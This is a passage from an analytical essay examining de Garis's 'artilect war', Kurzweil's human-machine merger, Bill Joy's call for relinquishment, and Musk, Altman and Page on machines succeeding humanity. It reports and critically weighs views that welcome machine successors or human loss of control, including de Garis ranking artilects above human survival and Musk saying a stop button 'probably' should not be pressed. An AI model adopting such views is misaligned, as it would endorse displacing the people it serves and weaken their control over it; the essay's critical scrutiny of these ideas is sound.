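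De Garis presents this complaint as one of the Terrans' more emotional arguments, but it is probably their best. It applies even if artilects are unlikely to kill anyone and are worth as much as Cosmists believe. People may risk their own lives for something they value, but they may not impose that risk on others without their consent.

The Terrans would also be afraid of anything so different from themselves. In the conference paper, de Garis says they will be horrified at the idea of their children becoming artilects and so "utterly alien to them". In an example from the manuscript, a young mother adds a device the size of a grain of sugar to her new baby's brain. The baby looks the same but now spends only about a trillionth of its mental capacity on human thoughts, so de Garis says the mother has in effect "killed" it.

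This example counts heavily against Moravec's comparison. Moravec wanted people to feel like parents towards machines, but here a mother loses her child because the child has become a machine. If that could break a bond that began at birth, people are unlikely to form such a bond with an artilect built in a factory.

The arithmetic doesn't show that the baby is dead, however. If its new brain has a trillion times the capacity of the old one, a trillionth of that is a whole human brain, so the child could be thinking as many human thoughts as before, alongside a great many others. Its mother needs to know whether the part that loves her still has any influence over what the child does.

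The Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and some of them hope that the quarrel will disappear once everybody has done the same. De Garis calls this naive, because the quarrel would disappear only if everyone changed at the same rate. Billions of people may not want to change at all, and they would be more frightened if they couldn't tell which of their neighbours had. Minsky's plan for people to rebuild themselves has the same problem.

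### The audience votes

De Garis used to end his talks by asking the audience to vote yes or no. According to the conference paper, he asked whether they "feel personally that humanity should build artilects", described as godlike and massively intelligent, "despite the risk" that highly advanced ones might decide to wipe out humanity. The vote usually split somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60.

This surprised de Garis, who recalls in the manuscript that he had expected about 10 per cent to vote for building artilects. He wondered whether people were voting more or less at random because the ideas were new to them, so in his talks he began to describe the horrors of gigadeath more clearly and put the Terran case more vividly. The votes stayed near the middle, and he concluded that most people were torn, as he was.

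They may have been, but the votes are weak evidence for it. He doesn't say how many audiences voted or how large they were, and people who go to a lecture on godlike machines are probably more attracted to the idea than most. They had also just listened for an hour or so to a speaker who admits he chose the names "Cosmist" and "Terran" to favour his own side. The question doesn't specify the size of the risk, and people who expect to die before the magnificent future arrives risk little by voting for it. Changing the talk was a sensible check, but the vote could have stayed the same because people were guessing, since guessers will split evenly after any talk.

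De Garis doesn't entirely trust the votes. He says the even split will make the conflict more bitter, but later in the manuscript he predicts that most people will side with the Terrans out of fear when it really matters.

### The war forecast

De Garis gets his figure of billions of deaths by extending a graph of war deaths to the late twenty-first century. He puts the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million deaths, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million.

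Three wars are too few to establish a reliable curve, and the projection depends heavily on the death toll used for the Second World War. If deaths in major wars grew at a steady percentage rate between about 1810 and 1942, and continued to grow at that rate, a toll of 50 million in the Second World War would lead to about 4 billion deaths in a war in 2090. A toll of 100 million would lead to about 17 billion, which is probably more people than there will be. The choice of wars also matters. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed perhaps 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s, as many as his figure for the First World War, and including it would break the smooth rise. No war since 1945 has come close to the Second World War in deaths, although nuclear weapons made far more killing possible. Even a good curve would show only how deadly major wars become, not whether anyone will fight over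 artilects.

De Garis gives two accounts of how the fighting starts. In the manuscript, he expects an accident with clever machines to lead to a worldwide ban. The Cosmists then form a secret society and send a few hundred people to an asteroid, disguised as miners or perhaps as a religious order. There they develop artilects and weapons to hold off the Earth, such as tiny self-copying machines that destroy plants or human brains. In the 2008 version, the Terrans take over a world government and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs while they still can, but the Cosmists have prepared for the attack.

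De Garis presents the details as speculation, but he calls a major war "almost certain" because each side would think the stakes too high to give way. The Terrans would regard killing millions of Cosmists as self-defence on behalf of billions. This reasoning is frightening because it makes some sense. If people became convinced that a laboratory was about to build something likely to kill everyone, some would certainly consider bombing it.

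But his story doesn't support a war between two halves of humanity. If nearly every government turned Terran, as he expects, a few hundred Cosmists on an asteroid would be more like a well-armed terrorist group, and police and inspectors might find them before they were ready. He replies that the dream of artilects would survive each defeat and inspire a new generation, until the Cosmists won. This is a real weakness of a ban, which fails if the builders succeed even once. But his reply better supports the claim that someone will eventually build artilects than the claim that billions will die in the attempt to stop them.

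### The builder's own position

De Garis gave several answers when asked which side he was on. In the essay of February 2001, he says he is both a Cosmist and a Terran. In the manuscript from the same year, he writes "publicly I'm Terran" and "Privately I'm Cosmist". He wanted to be remembered as the "father of the artificial brain" and dreaded becoming the "father of gigadeath". The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he describes a recurring nightmare in which artilects kill his human descendants.

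When he has to choose, however, de Garis chooses the artilects. He writes that the extinction of humanity would be "less significant than not seeing the birth of the artilects", and admits that this is monstrous in human terms. His endorsement is stronger than Moravec's. Moravec thought of the machines as humanity in a new form and expected them to preserve what people valued, while de Garis is prepared to accept human extinction without either assurance.

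De Garis defends his warnings by saying that people should have the chance to stop artilects, and he defends his research by saying that brain-like computers will be harmless and very useful for another thirty years or so. These defences conflict because, by his own economic argument, the industry will by then be so large that stopping it will be almost impossible. Someone who really wanted to leave people the choice would ask them to make it, or at least to agree on a limit, while the industry was still small.

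De Garis may have overestimated how much depended on him. In 1993 he began announcing plans for an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. In 2001 he had a machine that could handle about 75 million neurons, but no working brain. He tried to persuade the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on the ethics of artilects. According to de Garis, Singer replied that he couldn't place the ideas between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time".

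According to the conference paper, de Garis was still building in 2008, directing a four-year project in China to make an artificial brain from 15,000 evolved networks. In the paper he still describes himself as highly ambivalent, and he recommends a BBC programme in which he argued with the more optimistic inventor Ray Kurzweil over whether the rise of artilects would be good for humanity.

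## Ray Kurzweil and merging with machines

Kurzweil, who invented a reading machine for the blind and later became a researcher at Google, agrees with de Garis that machines will far surpass the human brain. But he expects no war between people and machines, because he thinks the two will merge. De Garis thought this hope naive. Kurzweil has defended the idea of merging in three books over twenty-five years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also took it up in an essay called *The Merge*.

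Kurzweil begins *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) by predicting that before the end of the twenty-first century, human beings will no longer be the most intelligent or capable beings on the planet. He then takes this back, because whether it is true "depends on how we define human".

### Descendants or ourselves

In the epilogue of the same book, Kurzweil imagines an asteroid heading for the Earth, like the one that apparently struck 65 million years ago. This time, he writes, "Our descendants and their technology" will blast it out of the sky, adding in brackets that "there's actually no distinction to be made here". This doesn't yet mean that people alive today will be among those descendants.

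He makes this stronger claim elsewhere. The book includes conversations with Molly, a fictional reader whom Kurzweil meets again in later decades. By 2099 she exists as software and, like the immortal people Minsky imagined, needs no heir. She quotes Woody Allen's remark that others may seek immortality through their work or descendants, but "I intend to achieve immortality by not dying."

Kurzweil's later books put more weight on continuity between humans and machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicts a world that is "still human but that transcends our biological roots". In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he writes that AI will be "an extension of ourselves" and not a competitor. Moravec had begun with the same view in the 1970s, in which humans merge with machines and so no separate being surpasses them.

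Readers who say that Kurzweil replaces the parent-child comparison with continuity are therefore mostly right, but the future he predicts also includes separate heirs. In the 1999 book, many of the minds of 2099 are machines that engineers designed from models of the human brain. They claim to be human, although none was ever a particular person. Kurzweil says machines won't replace us, but he also writes that computing technology "inevitably and rapidly overtakes the species that invented it", and he makes the merger the next step. Even his article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) appeared in Scientific American under a prediction that our creations will soon eclipse us, and that their own creations will eventually eclipse them.

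### Accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his prediction of a merger on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. As he stated it in 2024, information technologies become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Moore's law, the observation that transistors keep shrinking, is only one instance of this. He traces the trend in computing back to electromechanical machines of the 1880s, and expects some other technology to continue it when transistors can't shrink any further.

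Kurzweil illustrates how such growth catches people out with a story about a lake owner. The lily pads on the man's lake double in number every few days, but after months they still cover less than 1 per cent of the water, so he goes on holiday. While he is away, seven doublings multiply them by 128, and he returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead. The story is a good warning against judging a trend by its early stages, but it also shows the weakness of a forecast based on a trend, since the lilies stop doubling when they run out of space. Kurzweil replies that new technologies have always taken over when old ones reached their limits, which is true of computing so far but isn't guaranteed to continue.

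His own figures suggest steady rather than accelerating growth. In 2024 he calculated that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had in 2005, after inflation. Over eighteen years, that is a doubling about every sixteen months. In 1999 he had written that computers were doubling in speed every twelve months and would continue to do so. At that rate, speed would have increased about 260,000 times over the same period. The comparison is rough because speed and price are different measures, but it gives no support to his 2005 claim that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially.

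Merging with machines also requires advances that don't automatically follow from the trend in computing. Surgeons would still need to learn where to put the wires even if chips became cheaper, and a trial to check whether an implant is safe for ten years must run for that long.

### From brain scans to a larger brain

Kurzweil expects engineers to learn how the brain works by scanning it. He describes a crude method that was already possible in 1999, though far too slow. Technicians would freeze a brain, record every neuron and connection in one very thin slice, scrape the slice away and start on the next. He expects better scanners to eventually record the same detail in a living person without harm.

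Kurzweil distinguishes between understanding how the brain works and copying a particular person. For the first, engineers need only sample each region, work out its methods, improve them and build them into a machine. To copy a person, they must record every relevant detail, but don't need to understand it all. A machine built from the general design would inherit the human way of thinking but no individual's memories, so it would be at most a child of the species, and only a complete copy could claim to be someone who already exists.

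In Kurzweil's later books, people merge with machines mainly by enlarging their living brains. He expects people in the 2030s to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. At first this would work like a better memory or quicker perception. But because the artificial part grows exponentially and the biological part can't grow much, he predicts that the artificial part will soon have thousands of times more capacity, which would leave the original brain supplying less than a tenth of one per cent of the total. By the end of the century, according to the 2005 book, the artificial part would be "trillions of trillions of times more powerful".

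Kurzweil sees a human being who has grown, while De Garis, in his example of the mother and her baby, drew the opposite conclusion from almost the same calculation. Which view is right depends largely on whether the small biological part is still in charge. A rider weighs far less than her horse but decides where they go. She can do so only because she understands the journey better, whereas the artificial part of an enlarged mind would understand nearly everything better than the original brain.

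### 2029 and 2045

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge exchanging typed messages with a computer and a person couldn't tell which was which. He repeated the 2029 date for human-level AI in 2005 and 2024, and he has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under test rules stricter than most.

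Kurzweil's predictions about the merger have been less consistent. In 1999 he expected people to start moving their whole minds into machines in the second half of the century. In 2005 he predicted that the *Singularity* would arrive in about 2045. He uses the term for the point at which people have expanded their intelligence so much by merging with AI that nobody today can picture what follows. He borrows the word from mathematics and physics, and in 2024 he stressed that it is a metaphor, since exponential growth never becomes infinite.

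The 2024 book says that events have kept to this schedule, and *The Prophet*, a review in The New Republic, found him even more confident than before. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account of his forecasts, quotes him giving the same two dates but with different predictions for them. He says there that the machine of 2029 will be able to "do everything that any human being can do", which is a much harder test than holding a typed conversation. He also predicts that human intelligence will be multiplied "a billion fold" by 2045, while the 2024 book says "many millions-fold".

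### Jack and the other Jack

In the third chapter of the 1999 book, Kurzweil tests the idea of continuity with the story of a man called Jack. Jack is going deaf, so he gets an implant in his ear. It works so well that he switches on extra circuits that help him recognise speech. He buys implants for sight and memory, and finds that he now remembers some things he would rather have forgotten. After each operation Kurzweil asks whether this is still Jack, and each time it plainly is. Eventually Jack replaces his whole nervous system with faster and more reliable circuits. This is much like Moravec's operation, but it is spread over years and the patient wants each step for its own sake.

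In the second version, Jack does it all at once. A scanner reads his brain without harming it, and technicians install the results in a new brain and body. The new Jack remembers growing up, walking into the clinic and waking in better shape. But the old Jack is still there, and may not know that the new one exists.

Suppose the old Jack has a week to live. After the scan, the new Jack will love the old Jack's wife and finish his work, and the old Jack may be very glad of that. But he will still be dead in a week, whereas gradual replacement would have left nobody behind to die. For him the new Jack is an heir, far closer than any child could be, and he can take the comfort a dying parent takes in a child.

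Kurzweil sees this problem and argues both sides. In favour of survival, he points out that the matter in our bodies constantly changes. We are like the pattern water makes as it flows round rocks in a stream, which can last for years while the water itself is replaced in an instant. If a person is a pattern of this kind, the new Jack is the same person as the old one. Against this, he imagines the old Jack, who is about to be disposed of, noticing a flaw in the argument. He adds that using a scanner that destroyed the brain as it read it would make no moral difference, because if copying Jack and then killing him is murder, so is doing both at once and calling it a "transfer".

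Kurzweil doesn't resolve this in 1999. When Molly protests that a copy of her would be happy while she remained stuck in her old brain, he admits to "a little glitch in this regard". The Molly of 2099 says that she was scanned in portions over about a decade, and that society settled the question at least twenty years earlier. Kurzweil answers that she would think so, since she is on the other side. He is right that her testimony is very weak evidence, because a copy would say the same whether or not the original Molly had survived. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil admits that the dilemmas remain but favors the view that a person's identity lies in their pattern.

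That choice creates another problem for Kurzweil. If Jack is a pattern, replacing his material is harmless, but he doesn't survive if the pattern changes beyond recognition, which is what Kurzweil wants. Kurzweil could reply that babies also grow into adults who think nothing like them, and we still call each of them one person. That is a fair answer, but it makes identity depend on a slow, unbroken history, which supports the gradual route and not the scanned copy.

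Even the gradual route can leave it unclear whether a person has grown enormously or a machine has inherited her. By 2099 Molly has joined her mind to that of George, an artificial companion who seems never to have been human. When Kurzweil asks whether this was like a female spider devouring the male, she replies that "George is the big spider" and compares his mind to a large solar system. She has kept her old personality because it has sentimental value.

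### What the word "human" can do

Kurzweil's wider use of "human" has a sensible basis. Nobody thinks that an artificial hip or an ear implant makes a person less human, and there is no obvious point at which one more implant would. But the absence of a sharp line doesn't show that a person with one implant and a being that is almost entirely machine are alike. Kurzweil makes a similar point about when a human foetus becomes conscious. He finds it hard to believe that a fertilised egg is conscious, or that a baby about to be born isn't, although no sharp line separates the two.

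People who worry about replacement usually want to know whether they and their children will live and have a say in what happens. If merging works, those who merge will live and have a say, because they will be among the powerful minds of the future, whatever those minds are called. Kurzweil's broader use of the word "human" doesn't help anyone else. He could say that humans still ran the world even if everyone now alive had died childless and machines designed from brain scans had carried on and called themselves human.

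Kurzweil's own picture of 2099 includes people who decline to merge, whom he calls MOSHs, for "mostly original substrate humans". They have become hard to find. They can't take a meaningful part in conversation with enhanced minds, and Molly remarks that anyone doing serious work has left them behind. A "grandfather" law protects them, out of what she calls "a reverence for where we've been". The law resembles the arrangement Moravec proposed for retired humanity and has the same weakness, since the people it protects couldn't enforce it. MOSHs would see the enhanced majority as a separate group, whatever it called itself.

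In 2005 Kurzweil defined humanity in a way that would include people enhanced by technology, as the species that "inherently seeks to extend its physical and mental reach". A machine that set out to colonise the galaxy would easily meet this definition, even if it had learned nothing from people, and a man content with his garden would barely meet it.

The definition also leaves out consciousness, an issue on which Searle and Penrose had challenged Moravec. Kurzweil predicts that machines will claim to be conscious and that we will believe them, partly because they will be so persuasive. But he also says that no experiment could prove that anything is conscious, which leaves Penrose's objection to gradual replacement unanswered.

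### Bill Joy's reply

The best-known protest came from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in Wired, Joy (2000) dates his unease to autumn 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after they had both spoken at a conference. Kurzweil was arguing with John Searle that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle said this was impossible because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had thought of such machines as science fiction. He respected Kurzweil as an inventor, and was alarmed to hear him treat them as a near-term possibility.

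Joy read part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it came out. He was most troubled by the argument that people might drift into such dependence on machines that they could no longer switch them off. He didn't learn until he turned the page that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Joy thought Kaczynski's crimes were insane but still felt he had to answer the argument.

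Joy took a comparison between people and the animals of South America from Moravec's *Robot*. When a land bridge joined the continent to North America, the northern mammals had slightly better bodies and brains, and within a few thousand years they wiped out almost all the southern marsupials. Moravec thought superior robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. He wanted laws to delay this, but Joy noticed that he still expected robots to succeed us in the end.

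Joy found Kurzweil's alternative, downloading ourselves into our technology, no more comforting. He thought we would probably lose our humanity in the process, and that the robots "would in no sense be our children". He therefore rejected both the hope that the machines would be our heirs and the hope that they would be us. He asserted this more than he argued for it. A robot's existence might well be unlike a human's, but children can also lead lives their parents wouldn't recognise, and Joy doesn't explain how great a difference would stop the robots from being our children.

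His main argument is about danger and doesn't depend on that question. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics may one day need little more than knowledge, and their products could copy themselves, so a single mistake or malicious person could do unlimited harm. He proposed *relinquishment*, which meant giving up development of the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for some kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would check that laboratories complied, and scientists would take something like a doctor's oath. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. That decision is encouraging evidence that a country can be willing to stop, but it is a poor precedent for inspection, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons and secretly went on making them.

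John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid answered Joy by recalling the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a nuclear generator in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse, neither of which had arrived. This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, including Kurzweil's. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss the danger, since a forecast of disaster can be reasonable even if the disaster doesn't happen.

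Kurzweil had partly answered Joy's essay before it appeared. When Molly suggests that people should stop creating such powerful machines, he tells her, "We can't stop. The Law of Accelerating Returns forbids it!" She asks since when his law has been the law of the land, and he instead cites economic competition, curiosity and the benefits to health and prosperity. Moravec and de Garis relied on similar reasons, which suggest that stopping would be hard but not that it would be impossible.

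In his fuller reply, in the eighth chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil accepts that the dangers are real. He argues that a general ban would require a totalitarian state, deny treatment to the sick and lead the least responsible people to do the work in secret. He prefers narrow limits, such as a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, together with heavy spending on defences. This position is stronger than saying that nobody can stop, and somewhat closer to Joy's. It works only if the defences arrive before the weapons, and that can't be taken for granted because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

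Both men also thought the risk was high. In 1999 Kurzweil gave a planet at the Earth's stage "a better than even chance of making it through", and added that people had always accused him of optimism. Joy quoted this as a reason for alarm. In 2024 Kurzweil still wrote that if people fail to meet the challenges of these technologies, "our very survival is in question". Merging cannot help anyone killed before it becomes available, so even a reader who accepts that Jack is still Jack has reason to want slower progress toward these machines.

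## Humanity as a boot loader: Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Larry Page

Moravec suggested that people could take a parent's pride in machines that outdo them, and Kurzweil that people could become such machines. Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, offered no such comfort when he wrote on Twitter on 3 August 2014, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was "increasingly probable".

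A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer. When someone turns the computer on, the operating system, such as Windows, is still on the disk and can't run until it is in memory. The boot loader copies it there, hands over control and stops. This takes a few seconds, and most computer users have never heard of boot loaders.

### Boot loaders and parents

Parents, like a boot loader, start something that goes on without them. But a boot loader has no further use once the operating system is running, whereas bringing up a child takes about twenty years, and a mother may still be giving useful advice when her daughter is fifty.

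An operating system doesn't resemble its boot loader as a child resembles its parents, and the same boot loader can start several quite different systems. Musk's comparison therefore keeps the forecast that machines will displace people but not the claim that they descend from us.

The boot loader metaphor also removes any bond between people and their machine successors. Moravec could appeal to grown children who look after elderly parents, but an operating system owes its boot loader nothing. A boot loader usually stays on the computer because it is needed at the next startup, but a superintelligence that could repair and restart itself would have no such reason to keep people.

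The boot loader comparison understates how much influence people would have over a superintelligence. A boot loader starts an operating system that programmers have already written, whereas people would have to build the superintelligence and choose what it learned from. The comparison also implies that humanity's purpose is to switch on its successor.

Arena's *The Silicon Man*, an essay prompted by Musk's posts, accepts this suggestion and proposes that "man evolved to mine the silicon". A finch's curved beak is for cracking nuts, although nobody designed it, and people might be for building superintelligence in the same sense. But finches have curved beaks because cracking nuts helped earlier finches survive and breed. None of our ancestors survived by building a superintelligence, so evolution can't have shaped people for that purpose.

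Even a real purpose might not be comforting. The writer recalls the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of people who discover that aliens bred them for food. They would know why they existed, but hardly any of them would feel better for it. To make the boot loader's role more attractive, the writer compares it to that of immigrants who gave up their old culture so that their children could live better, which is again a comparison with parents. The immigrants knew and loved their children, and many of them lived to share the better life.

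### From 2014 to 2025

Musk meant the 2014 post as a warning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* reported that he was then recommending books on the dangers of AI, including Nick Bostrom's new book on superintelligence. He made the phrase well known, though he may not have been the first to use it. The idea is much older. Gigaom's *AI Minute* compares the post with Samuel Butler's letter of 1863, although Butler's machines still needed people. By June 2026 the phrase had spread far enough for the Lifeboat Foundation to use it in the title of an interview with Hugo de Garis, *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026).

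By September 2018 Musk sounded resigned. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, but nobody had listened (transcript by The Singju Post). It now felt to him as if "we are the biological bootloader for AI", because people keep building cleverer machines and will eventually have only a very small share of all intelligence. He said this was not necessarily bad, but it would be outside human control.

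In the same conversation he weakened his own comparison by describing AI as largely the human id "writ large", meaning that it reflects the primitive drives, such as hate and fear, that people express online. If he is right, AI inherits a good deal from people, but these are traits most parents would not want to pass on.

TechSpot reported that Musk used the phrase again on 29 August 2019, in a public conversation in Shanghai with Jack Ma of the Chinese company Alibaba. On 2 April 2025, Musk wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence".

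This time he left out "hope" and "unfortunately". The Arena article takes the post as a sign that Musk had given up. Oligarch Watch, in *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act*, goes further and claims that he all but called superintelligence the point of humanity. The post doesn't support either reading very well, because Musk makes a forecast without saying whether he welcomes it. He had also stopped expressing regret by 2018, so the change, if there was one, came well before 2025. And in 2014 he had hoped that people were not *just* a boot loader, which would let them start a superintelligence and still have a future of their own. The later post doesn't rule that out.

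His view of what people should do has changed more clearly. In 2018 he complained that nobody would slow down AI development. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten. He could see no way to stop this, but said that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely result was abundance for everyone.

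The interviewer reminded Musk that he had once put the chance of robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, and asked whether he still thought so. Musk gave no figure, but said that the universe would probably end in a cold grey soup, so that "it really is all about the journey". That distant end is no better a reason for calm about a nearer danger than Moravec's reminder that everyone dies.

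The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, an article on the same interview, observes that optimism suits Musk's business interests, since his companies now build both AI systems and robots. That is a reason to give his optimism less weight, but it doesn't show that he is insincere. Working on the technology every day might have made him more hopeful.

### Along for the ride

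Musk still says that he wants people to survive. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether SpaceX's plan to settle Mars meant that AI would carry on there even if something happened to the humans. Musk agreed, but said he was "very pro-human" and wanted people to be "along for the ride". He expected human intelligence eventually to make up less than 1 per cent of all intelligence, and he didn't think humans could stay in charge with such a small share.

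If people could not control the machines, they would depend on the machines' values. The stated mission of Musk's AI company, xAI, is to understand the universe, and he thinks a machine that shared this aim would protect humanity. He argues that understanding the universe takes curiosity, and that a curious machine would want to see what became of people because a planet with people is more interesting than one with only rocks.

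Patel pointed out that humans are curious too, but have not helped chimpanzees spread. Musk replied that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees and had instead set aside protected areas for them. Patel also suggested that a machine might find something more interesting to make out of the same atoms. Musk answered that destroying humanity would allow only a tiny increase in the number of robots and would lose all the information associated with people.

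Musk's last answer is his best, because machines with the resources of a whole solar system would need very little of them to keep people alive. But curiosity would protect people less well than affection would. A biologist can find mice fascinating and still keep them in cages, and chimpanzees are endangered even though they have reserves. A few thousand people, or a simulation of them, might also be enough to satisfy a machine's curiosity. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, calls Musk's ideas about how to make AI turn out well "confused at best".

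Musk relies on more than curiosity. He told Patel that he would remind xAI's chatbot, Grok, about humanity by saying "that's your daddy". Two months later, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he told a court that superhuman AI is like a "very smart child", whose parents can't control it once it grows up but can teach it honesty and integrity. So Musk, who calls humanity a boot loader when he predicts its future, compares it to a parent when he explains what the builders of AI should do. The parent comparison is more useful to builders, because a child's upbringing affects how it turns out. It would be more reassuring if AI also had a child's attachment to its parents, since Minsky thought this attachment was how children come to share their parents' values.

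A child is separate from its parents, and Musk has also hoped to avoid such a separation between humans and AI. In an April 2017 post quoted in Fortune (2017), he described his aspiration as "to avoid AI becoming other". His company Neuralink makes brain implants for this purpose. He told Rogan that people already have two layers of mind: the limbic system, which handles basic drives and emotions, and the cortex, which does most of the thinking. He hopes to add AI as a third layer, connected by an implant because typing with thumbs is far too slow.

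According to Musk, the cortex is the more intelligent layer, yet it mostly works to satisfy the limbic system. Perhaps an artificial layer could serve the whole brain in the same way, which suggests an answer to the worry that the small biological part of an enlarged mind would no longer be in charge. But the cortex and the limbic system share a body, so neither can outlive the other. An AI layer in a company's data centre could keep running after its owner died, and the company could alter it while the owner was alive.

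### Altman's two options

Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI with Musk in 2015, combined the boot loader metaphor with the older comparison of machines to offspring in his 2017 blog post *The Merge*. He wrote that "We will be the first species ever to design our own descendants." He guessed that people would either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and "fade into an evolutionary tree branch", or work out how to merge successfully with machines.

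These images don't fit together, because a boot loader has no descendants. If the AI that replaced people were their descendant, people would be its parents, and fading away would resemble the old age Moravec imagined. Altman's image of a tree branch also makes humans and AI relatives, since branches grow from the same trunk. A side branch can survive for a long time, as bonobos have alongside humans, so his first option could mean anything from extinction to a quiet life out of the way.

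Altman prefers merging because he thinks two species that both want to be dominant will fight, since only one can succeed. He thinks it would be better to have "one team" whose members all care about each other's well-being.

Altman's argument assumes that the machines will want to be dominant. They might, since engineers can't fully predict what machines will want, but he gives no reason to think so. He also assumes that people who merged with machines would be on the same side. Humans are already one species and have fought each other throughout history. Those who merged could keep fighting, and anyone who refused to merge would be outside the team.

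Altman's examples weaken his case. He believes the merge has already started, because phones control what people do, social media feeds control how they feel, and search engines control what they think. He admits that he became extremely addicted to the internet and that he is angry and unhappy more often. The merge he describes sounds more like a relationship that serves the owners of the algorithms but not the users than like a team whose members look after each other.

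He also uses "merge" very broadly. He writes that it could mean putting electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". But friendship with a chatbot would leave people as separate from AI as before, and no harder to replace.

Humanity has options besides fading and merging. Governments could forbid superhuman AI or delay it, or companies could build systems that are superhuman only at narrow tasks. People could live under the protection of machines without joining them, as Moravec expected many to do. Altman mentions another possibility in his first paragraph, a genetically enhanced species that overtakes today's humans.

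Altman dismisses the idea of stopping because he thinks science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow. That could take a long time, though. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later nobody is known to have cloned a person. Altman also ends by calling for worldwide coordination, which he says takes time to arrange. If governments could cooperate well enough to make a merge go well, they might also be able to delay it. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter sympathetic to the merge, objects, much as Kurzweil did to Joy, that strict limits would need unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. That may be too much to accept, but readers can't compare it with the harms of fading or merging if Altman presents those as the only choices.

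The Truthdig article *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that a successful merge would itself make our species extinct. This is too strong if those who merge remain the same people, since nobody would have died. But neither of Altman's options leaves people like those alive today in control of the world.

Altman is still interested in merging. The blogger dataojitori reports that in January 2026 OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, Altman's own company for connecting brains to computers (*The Merge is a Business Plan*, 2026). Altman therefore benefits if his customers believe that they will fade away unless they merge. That doesn't make the belief false, but it is a reason to examine it carefully.

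Altman has since described OpenAI's aims differently. The Nation (2026) quotes him as saying it wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". The Nation's writer contrasts this with the 2017 post and suspects that Altman was trying to calm people who feared for their jobs. The two statements are partly compatible, since an implant that improves someone's memory augments that person without replacing anyone. But a tool is neither a descendant nor a rival species, and Altman may have changed his mind. Even so, his statement of OpenAI's aims doesn't address his earlier prediction that superhuman AI would arrive whether or not people wanted it.

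### Larry Page and the word "speciesist"

Musk says that OpenAI exists because of a quarrel about whether machines could take humanity's place. In April 2026 he testified in his lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the organisation's original non-profit mission. He told the jury that he had once asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to his testimony, as printed in Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Page replied that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk called that insane, and Page called him a "speciesist", someone who favours his own species merely because it is his own.

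Musk had told this story many times before. The physicist Max Tegmark gave an earlier account in *Life 3.0* (2017), in which the two men debate at a party in California. There, too, Page accuses Musk of being a speciesist, but he also argues that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Musk keeps asking how Page can be so confident that digital minds won't destroy everything people care about.

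Tegmark describes Page as an optimist who expects things to go well, while Musk describes him as someone who wouldn't mind if everyone died. The difference is crucial because many people could agree with the first position, but very few with the second.

The story rests largely on what Musk and Tegmark have said. Musk was under oath, but he was also trying to convince a jury that he had founded OpenAI for humanity's benefit. Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* reports that lawyers disputed how much AI safety had mattered to him. He had also fallen out with Page. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified that Page never spoke to him again after Musk recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever to OpenAI. Tegmark had less reason to make Page look bad, but he wasn't entirely independent of Musk, who had given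 ten million dollars to the institute Tegmark co-founded.

Later accounts disagree on the year of the argument. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk places it at Musk's birthday party in 2013, while The New York Times, also in 2023, placed it at his 2015 party. The date matters to Musk's claim about OpenAI, which he helped found in December 2015, because an insult from that summer is more likely to have prompted him than one from two years earlier. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI, but the verdict doesn't settle what Page said. Musk said he planned to appeal.

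Page probably defended machine successors and used the word "speciesist", since both accounts include this. It is much less certain that he was content for humanity to die out.

Page's accusation would be fair against someone who thought a conscious machine's suffering mattered less because the machine was made of silicon. But Musk could object to the extermination of humanity without believing that. A woman who doesn't want her neighbours to kill her family isn't claiming that the neighbours matter less. To think human extinction would be fine, Page would have to believe that killing people does no harm overall if equally valuable beings replace them. Almost nobody thinks the birth of one person makes up for the murder of another.

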